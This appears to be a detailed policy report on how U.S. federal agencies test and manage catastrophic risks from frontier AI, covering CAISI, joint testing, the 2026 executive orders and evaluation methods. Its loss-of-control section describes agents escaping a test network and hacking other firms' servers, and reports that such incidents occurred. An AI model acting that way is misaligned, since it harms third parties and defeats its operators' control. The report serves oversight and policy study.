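# Building and measuring U.S. government capacity to manage catastrophic risks from advanced AI

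## What does it mean for a government to have the capacity to manage catastrophic AI risk?

The U.S. government's capacity to manage catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is its practical ability to notice such risks, judge how serious they are, and contain them. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of mass casualties or of damage to society on a national or global scale. Several federal bodies share this work. The one closest to the technology is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department whose staff test advanced AI models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

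Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. This group changes every few months as companies release new systems. Federal policy also has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 directs agencies to build a classified benchmark, and directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, to give this designation to any model above a set threshold. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model with middling hacking skills but dangerous knowledge of virology would apparently fall outside the category.

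### Three families of risk

Weapons of mass destruction (biological, chemical and nuclear) are one family of catastrophic risks. Suppose someone with a little laboratory training is trying to grow a dangerous virus and keeps failing at a step that published papers gloss over. A model trained on the literature diagnoses the failure from a description and suggests changes until the culture grows. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with textbooks and a search engine. In 2026, uplift was still largely a question for testing. That year the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI's work would cost and said policymakers need better evaluations to find out, among other things, whether a given model gives meaningful help with bioweapons.

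The evidence was firmer for cyberattack. In this pathway, a model reads the code of a widely used operating system and finds a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The model then writes a working attack, and whoever controls the model strikes hospitals, banks or utilities before the flaw is fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-days across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Few people who followed the episode still thought the danger was hypothetical, even though the number of flaws doesn't measure successful attacks and defenders who get the list first can repair the software.

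Unlike the other risks, loss of control needs no malicious person. It mostly concerns agents, which are models with software tools that let them carry out long tasks by themselves. For example, a company might test an agent's hacking skill inside a closed network, and the agent might find a misconfigured gateway, reach the internet and break into another firm's servers because something there would help it finish the task. The catastrophic version is the same behavior in a more capable system that its operators cannot shut down. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby breaches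 its operator's limits or safeguards. If an attacker has hijacked the agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies regard its actions as instructed and classify the case as misuse. An agent that moves money without permission or operates machinery it should have left alone also causes a control incident, even if no hacking is involved.

By autumn 2026 such incidents had occurred, though none was catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

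### Capacity, mandate, authority and will

Capacity is the ability to carry out a function when needed. It is easily confused with mandate, authority and political will. A mandate is a task that a law, order or plan assigns to a named agency. Authority is the legal power to demand information, or to compel or forbid an action. Political will is the willingness of the people in charge to use the mandate, authority and capacity they have.

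The events of May and June 2026 illustrate the difference between a government's resources, its will and its authority. In late May, Trump was ready to sign an executive order on AI, and AI executives had already been invited to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he called off the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. He signed a nearly identical order on June 2. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026) reports that companies may voluntarily submit their strongest models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The government presumably had the same testers and computers in both months, and only its will had changed. Its authority did not grow,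 since the order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

A government can also have the will to act before it has the capacity. IFP writes that in the days after Mythos appeared, the White House hurriedly assembled an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. These officials were concerned but lacked preparation, which takes longer to develop than concern.

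A government office can have a mandate and money and still lack capacity. Suppose one office has biologists and engineers who have written a careful set of tests for bioweapons uplift, but it cannot get the newest model from the company that owns it. A second office has a signed agreement and thirty days alone with the model, but no one on its staff can do more than ask the model questions. Neither office can tell the president whether the model is dangerous. The second may do more harm, because a model's measured ability depends heavily on the tools and prompts that testers build around it, so unskilled testers will tend to get reassuring results.

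Something like a shortage of access has already occurred, since IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A shortage of experts is harder to see from outside, but IFP says it is why policymakers get few AI briefings and why the ones they get are bland. IFP has reason to emphasize these gaps because it is arguing for a larger CAISI budget. Even so, the two shortages call for different remedies, since more money for CAISI would not by itself have given CISA access to Mythos.

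### Five functions

The job itself breaks down into five functions.

Officials need to *see what is coming*, which means knowing roughly what U.S. and foreign models will be able to do some months ahead. That takes regular contact with developers, intelligence on foreign projects, and people who can judge whether a claimed advance is real.

To *test and judge* a model is to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards, and then interpret the results. Judging is separate work because a virology test score, for example, is useful to a government only once someone has worked out who could exploit the model's virology skills, how much damage they could do, and how far to trust the score.

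To *decide* is to choose a response while the choice still matters, which requires a person or body responsible for making it. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. That determines which models qualify for early government access, but not what happens if that access reveals a serious danger.

To *act* is to carry out the decision. The June order relies on CISA's binding directives to federal agencies, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws, and criminal prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. These measures protect targets and punish attackers, but none of them keeps a model off the market.

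To *recover* is to restore what failed, find out what happened, and fix the weakness before it causes another failure. Federal work on this was still early in late 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST was planning to revise its main incident-response guide for AI following a workshop with more than 400 participants. Some participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders.

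These functions resemble the five stages in the *Key Practices* document (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), but those stages are for companies that train and test agents. A company's engineers can switch off their own system, whereas a government has to find out about someone else's and then needs consent or legal power to act on it. The functions also depend on one another. Early warning gives testers months instead of days, and an excellent test is wasted if nobody is responsible for deciding what to do about the result.

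### Why the companies hold the information

Governments have long experience of managing floods and epidemics, and it is tempting to borrow their methods. The trouble is that in those fields the state can observe the hazard for itself. Federal agencies run the stream gauges and issue the river forecasts, and decades of records let hydrologists estimate how often a river will overtop its banks. During an epidemic, doctors and laboratories have legal duties to report certain diseases, and any competent laboratory with a sample can study the pathogen. (Foreign governments sometimes conceal outbreaks, so the contrast is not perfect. But a virus that spreads soon shows itself to a great many people.)

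A frontier model, by contrast, is developed in a private company's data centers, and outsiders may not know about it until the company announces it or something goes wrong. Its developer knows what it can do, what it did in testing and when it will go on sale. According to IFP, government knows much less than industry because companies keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors, and what does become public circulates among specialists without reaching the agencies. The company that knows most about a model's hazards also stands to profit from releasing it. There is also no long record to extrapolate from, because each generation of models can do things its predecessors could not.

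Cars are a closer comparison, because companies build them too. But federal safety officials crash-test cars themselves and publish the data, while testing of AI models has depended on what developers agree to share, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports.

Testers need no one's permission to evaluate open-weight models, because the developers publish them for anyone to download. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models this way, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to the center's news list at NIST. But the government learns what these models can do at the same time as everyone else, after the weights are public and nobody can recall them.

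### One center, three names

The Biden administration founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, within NIST. It worked through voluntary arrangements with developers and ran joint tests of unreleased models with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

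CAISI's tone changed more than its testing did. It kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's list also has the center assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and guard American companies against what he regards as needless foreign regulation. The list does not name loss of control, but "such as" does not exclude it, and the center later co-wrote the October 2026 guidance on the subject. The center has never worked only on catastrophic risk. When its chief of staff presented its focus areas in March 2026, the list in NIST (2026) began with the spread and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy.

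The White House's *AI Action Plan*, a national strategy released on July 23, 2025, gave CAISI a broader mandate but did not change its authority. The plan aims to put the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed that section for recognizing that the most powerful systems may soon pose novel risks, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, took the plan's passage on "Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" as the starting point for NIST's work on the subject. The plan is a weak source of power. IFP notes that it is a "should" and not a "shall", and Lazzarotti, in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, observes that it introduced no new laws or regulatory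 mandates.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward human-defined objectives, which would seem to include spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. An "SI agent" in an October 2026 guidance document therefore means any AI agent, regardless of how capable it is.

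That could change, because Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kratsios was given 60 days, with a deadline at the end of November. Mondaq expects mostly administrative effects in the near term, but a wider definition could eventually change the reach of contract terms and reporting duties that use the current one.

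The center took its third name soon afterwards, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by October 12, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most writing about the center still uses CAISI, which is easier to follow across documents. The center's tasks have hardly changed. The list on its official page in late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI".

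The center formally remains part of NIST, but its position is less settled in practice. Its page is on the institute's website, and the October guidance gives its name as "NIST CAISSI". *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head in July 2026. In October, however, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

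## Which federal bodies share the job, and who coordinates them?

Several federal bodies share the job. Most are older than frontier models and bring knowledge or powers they acquired for other purposes. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, understand nuclear weapons because they design them. The agencies' expertise is broad, but nearly every agency needs something from another before it can do its part. The table matches the main bodies to the five functions.

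| Body | Main function | Distinctive asset | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Test and judge | Testing agreements with developers | No power to demand a model |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Act | Legal control over exports of chips and technology | Depends on others to test models |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Test and judge | Nuclear weapons knowledge, secure supercomputers | No named task in the June 2026 order |
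| NSA and the rest of the intelligence community | See what is coming; test and judge | Intelligence on foreign projects | Cannot share much of what it knows |
| CISA and the rest of Homeland Security | Act; recover | Binding directives to civilian agencies, contacts with utilities and hospitals | No general power over private companies |
| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | Test and judge | Experience with AI in military use | No authority over civilian products |
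| Health agencies | See what is coming; recover | Biologists, disease surveillance, medical stockpiles | No named task in the June 2026 order |
| White House science and cyber offices | Decide | Ability to bring departments together | No laboratories or test teams |
| Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Decide; check the others | Laws, money and audits | Slow to act, no model testing |

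### Warning and testing

Warning of foreign AI projects comes mainly from the intelligence community, which includes the CIA and the NSA. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may hear about a Chinese company's next model before anyone can download it. Interception is much less useful at home, where the law restricts spying on Americans and where companies build most of the strongest models. To learn about those models, the NSA depends on the developers' cooperation, as CAISI does. The NSA's AI Security Center got a larger role with industry in June 2026. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, directs the center and several departments to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

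CAISI works more closely with developers. NIST said in March 2026 that CAISI's agreements with them give its staff access to models before and after release, and waive the companies' terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. In some subjects, CAISI's staff can't grade the models' answers without help.

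Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about bomb design, only someone who knows the real design can tell whether the answer is right, and federal law treats such knowledge as secret from the moment of its creation. A company without cleared staff therefore can't lawfully write the answer key for such a test. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have staff who can. They also have powerful computers on classified networks, where they can test a company's model without exposing either the model or the weapons data.

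Biology requires different help, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in public journals and the harder part is making an experiment work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, has access to scientists who know where such work usually fails. Other health agencies track outbreaks and keep stockpiles of drugs and vaccines, so they would do much of the recovery work after an attack. But they can't easily tell from a cluster of sick patients whether an AI model helped cause the outbreak.

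The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. It helps the armed forces adopt AI, so it can see how models behave in military work, but it also has a reason to want them in service quickly. NSPM-11 has a similar tension. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

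### Deciding and acting

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. Its rules have the force of law, so it is one of the few bodies in the table that can stop a company from doing something. In 2026 the administration limited the release of an Anthropic model through an export-control ban that it eventually lifted, as Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The bureau specializes in knowing who is buying a technology and where it will end up. It would presumably have to ask CAISI, the NSA or a national laboratory whether a particular model is dangerous.

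CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, but it mostly has to persuade banks and power companies to do so. Its influence over them depends on working relationships, which are harder to maintain now that it has lost many of its staff. In October 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, also part of Homeland Security, organizes relief after disasters and would do so whether or not AI had played a part.

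Two White House offices were coordinating policy before October 2026. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, works on technology strategy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, works on cybersecurity strategy. Both can call departments to a meeting and brief the president's staff, but neither has a laboratory.

Only Congress can pass a law that gives companies new duties, and it controls federal spending. Its audit office, GAO, can examine agency records and report that a program is late or badly run. But GAO cannot make the agency fix the problem, and its access to federal files doesn't extend to data a private developer keeps on its own servers.

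### How TRAINS combines their knowledge

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce (TRAINS) is the standing arrangement for joint testing. CAISI set it up in November 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and chairs it. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
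- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- NIH, from the health department

The taskforce's remit includes cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks. Each member is supposed to lend experts, equipment and other resources.

CAISI obtains a model under one of its agreements, and evaluators from other agencies may then help test it through the TRAINS taskforce. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. To test whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, for example, CAISI could supply the model and the software that runs it through many attempts, while a government chemist wrote the questions and judged whether the answers would work. CAISI then passes the findings to national security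 agencies for use in their own missions, which NIST lists as one of the taskforce's goals.

The taskforce's membership has grown, but it is unclear by how much. In March 2026, NIST's slides still listed essentially the founding group. A May update to the taskforce's page gave the total as more than 10 agencies but did not name the new ones. Part of the difference may come from counting offices within a department separately.

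It is even harder to tell what TRAINS has produced. NIST describes the members' work as new benchmarks, joint risk assessments and red-teaming (organized attempts to make a model misbehave), but gives no finished example on the taskforce's page or in the March slides. The figure of 40 evaluations is for CAISI and doesn't include a count of those that involved another agency. Secrecy could explain the lack of examples, since the intended readers are officials with clearances. It also means that outsiders can't tell whether the taskforce is actively doing this work or only meeting and sharing slides.

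TRAINS has outlasted a change of administration and the renaming of its parent organization, so the member agencies presumably get something from it. It pools testers, but NIST's description doesn't mention any power to decide what should happen after a bad result.

### What the June order assigns

The June order, number 14409, divides the work differently. The table is based on the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). "War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and OMB is the Office of Management and Budget.

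| Task | Lead | Named partners | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None | July 2 |
| Do the same for the Pentagon's systems | Secretary of War | None | July 2 |
| Issue directives for civilian networks, expand AI-enabled defenses, widen access to security tools | CISA | OMB, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
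| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | None | August 1 |
| Build a classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for covered models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
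| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
| Give priority to prosecuting AI-aided computer crime | Attorney General | None | No date |

CISA completed the most concrete part of its task three weeks before the July 2 deadline. On June 10, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer less serious ones. Days earlier, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, had said the directive would carry out the order, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). The rest of the task is less clear-cut and includes helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, among them covered frontier models "where appropriate".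 CISA probably could not have finished that part by July 2, because officials had until August 1 to decide which models were covered.

Treasury's clearinghouse was 12 days late. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, and said that it had already begun taking in reports of software flaws. The purpose is sensible enough. When AI tools find flaws by the thousand, many people will report the same one, and somebody has to check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which repairs come first. The announcement left basic matters open, however. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. (A list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be a valuable thing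 to steal.)

In August, CISA and Treasury launched the Gold Eagle software, which supplements CISA's existing system for disclosing flaws by screening reports before they enter it, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The experts interviewed by Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help in deciding what to patch first. Funding is another weak point, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

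The administration says it finished the framework for early access on time. An official confirmed on Monday, August 3, that it was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026). One of his questions is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters for CAISI's joint testing with the British institute.

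The order requires no public report of completion for the other dated tasks. The tasks given to the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems would be hard to audit even with one, because their only instruction is to "prioritize" cyber defense by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

The order does not name CAISI, the Energy Department, or any health agency. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. The order therefore created a second route for government testing, which is separate from CAISI and TRAINS and measures only cyber skill.

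That choice is defensible because Mythos had just shown that the cyber danger was real, and the NSA knows how to attack computers and has secure places to work. The order also allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate", so the NSA can call in CAISI or a weapons laboratory. However, a month after the signing, the Congressional Research Service found that the roles and resources for building the benchmark were unclear.

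The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role on other grounds, because the same director sets the standard and then rules on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that the government keep the final decision. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", the organizations that get early use of a covered model. The government's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to these partners, which may be well before the public gets it.

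### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn, at least two parts of the government were testing models, a third was responsible for export controls, and the clearinghouse had no publicly named operator. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (SIF) to coordinate the federal effort. Its chair, Jay Clayton, had become Director of National Intelligence, the head of the intelligence community, two months earlier. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes a career in corporate law and financial regulation, including more than three years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He has experience with cybersecurity but is not an AI researcher.

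Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account of the force's structure, drawing on press reports of a charter. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Outside participants include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, who had lobbied against the June order before Trump signed it. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

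The force's reported charter covers far more than the order, including biosecurity, the water supply, energy, finance, transportation, agriculture and emergency services. It also has the force consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Trump wants the force to hear from a wide range of groups, including consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

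The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the proper federal role. Several outlets give this figure, but Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) both take it from Reuters, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The report would be due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or later if the charter sets a later start date.

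The force's legal basis is also uncertain. Trump announced it in a post on his social network, Truth Social, and accounts of its creation cite that post or the charter but don't mention a founding statute or executive order. Executive Order 14434, which he signed five days earlier, concerns the wording "super intelligence". A president can have his own officials meet and write a report without a statute, but meeting gives them no new power over companies. They can still use the powers of their own offices. For instance, Ferguson's commission can investigate a company, and Kupor can change how agencies hire. The White House has not disclosed a budget for the force or any powers specific to it.

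### Does a White House coordinator help?

A developer with a new model in late 2026 might have had to deal with CAISI under a testing agreement, the NSA under the June order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security if export rules applied. If those offices disagreed, none could overrule the others. CAISI is especially poorly placed to settle such a dispute because it is a small center inside an institute inside a department. In July, before the force existed, Gold reported that the administration's "seemingly haphazard" handling of new models had led to widespread industry calls for more consistent rules.

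Clayton's force can take a disagreement, or an alarming test result, directly to the president. It can also convene companies. On December 3 its members met the six signatories of the Accord, the voluntary safety agreement of September 29. To implement it, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have so far only promised these steps, but CAISI could not easily have obtained those promises by itself.

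The force's main weakness is that it has no known technical staff of its own. At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", a judgment that requires cryptographers. A coordinator can make up for this by borrowing experts from other agencies, but small agencies have few to spare. The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House is an example.

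Clayton also runs the intelligence community, which complicates his role as chair of the force. Intelligence agencies have sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Outlook India. Clayton may be a fair judge of the argument between the NSA and CAISI, but only the NSA works under him.

Trump or a successor could end the force as quickly as he announced it, because Congress did not create it by law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorization, Hindustan Times reports. President Biden's main order on AI, signed in October 2023, assigned some tasks similar to those in the June 2026 order, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. TRAINS and the center that chairs it survived, perhaps because both had staff and routine work inside the agencies.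 The National Cyber Director's office has firmer protection, since Congress created it by law and a president cannot abolish it with an order.

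## What can government evaluators test, and how good are the tests?

Clayton's force has no test team of its own, so what it can tell the president about a model depends on evaluations that other offices run. By late 2026, the published evaluations covered hacking skill in some detail, biology and chemistry thinly, and loss of control hardly at all.

### How an evaluation runs

If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, the developer and the testers must first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they can have it, and who will see the results. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a company can offer less than the testers want.

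What testers can learn depends on which version of the model they use. Testers who use the public interface learn what a customer could get out of the model, but when it refuses a question, they can't tell whether it knows the answer. To find out, they need a version without safeguards. "System-level" safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, while "model-level" safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of American models with system-level safeguards off and model-level safeguards on, so any model that still refused a task would have scored below its true ability.

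Testers have the fullest access when they hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and study its inner workings. CAISI ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, which kept CAISI's unpublished questions from the developer, Z.ai. CAISI did not remove the model's refusals, although anyone who downloads the weights can.

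Testers also need a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they want and what they already have. They need a different test for a novice trying to make a nerve agent than for a criminal who has already broken into a company's network. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes several kinds of evaluation. An expert capability assessment measures whether a system can do specialized work at a professional level. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the system is to behave in a certain way. A human uplift study measures uplift directly by comparing people who have the system with people who don't.

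The next step is to build the task. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon researchers, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The scoring software checks for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker likes, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

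The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability so that the test doesn't understate it. Testers usually put the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools, read the results and choose its next step. They also set a budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These choices can change scores noticeably. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. IFP points out that evaluators must experiment to find the most effective set-up, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see how it reached its answers.

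A uniform test allows fair comparisons between models but may underestimate how dangerous a model is. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) controlled the scaffold and token budgets across its benchmarks so that it could compare models. That is the right method for ranking them, but an attacker would look for the set-up that worked best with one particular model.

A raw score means little without a baseline. One option is to time human experts on the same task. Another is to compare the model with older models whose effects people have already seen. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

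p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the results so that a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. Putting all of a model's skills on one scale can hide an unusual strength, which CAISI partly corrects for by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

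Finally, the testers report to officials, who need an interpretation they can act on, and to the developer, who may be able to fix a weakness before release. But the developer may not receive the results of classified tests under the June order, which lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). Budd, a Republican senator, made this point in a letter to the White House asking that CAISI be free to publish its research, after reports that the administration had told it to stop.

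### What only a government can add

Private companies and academic groups can do most of this, and IFP acknowledges that industry already excels at general tests of ability. A government can add secret knowledge that they lack, such as the weapons laboratories' expertise in bomb design. Intelligence agencies may also know which methods a hostile group has tried and where it got stuck.

Suppose an agency learns that a foreign group failed to make a toxin because one reaction kept spoiling the product. Government chemists could then ask a new model to solve that problem, while an outside tester would have to guess which step mattered. But the question is secret because it reveals what the agency knows, and a correct answer is secret too. The testers therefore need a secure facility where they can use the model and the intelligence together. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed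 building one for this purpose.

It is hard to tell from public documents how much the government uses these advantages. DualChem, the best-documented recent test that CAISI helped develop, needed none of them. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. DualChem came out in October 2026, 20 months after the partners announced their agreement. That is a long time when companies release new models every few months, though Scale says it could now build similar tests in other fields.

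Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had both peaceful and dangerous uses. It is hard to judge danger from the 67 percent score without knowing how a novice with a search engine would do, and whether a novice with the model could carry out the work in a laboratory. The government's guidance on such studies is still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22.

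### What CAISI has published

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. Both models are now far behind the frontier. Since those tests, CAISI's main public evaluations have been of Chinese models, with American models for comparison.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first of these evaluations in September 2025. The next, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, followed in December. Two more appeared in July 2026, after the reported halt. One covered GLM-5.2, and the other was a joint report with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

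| Published | Chinese model | Capability tests | Main comparison models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 13 of 19 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best U.S. model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
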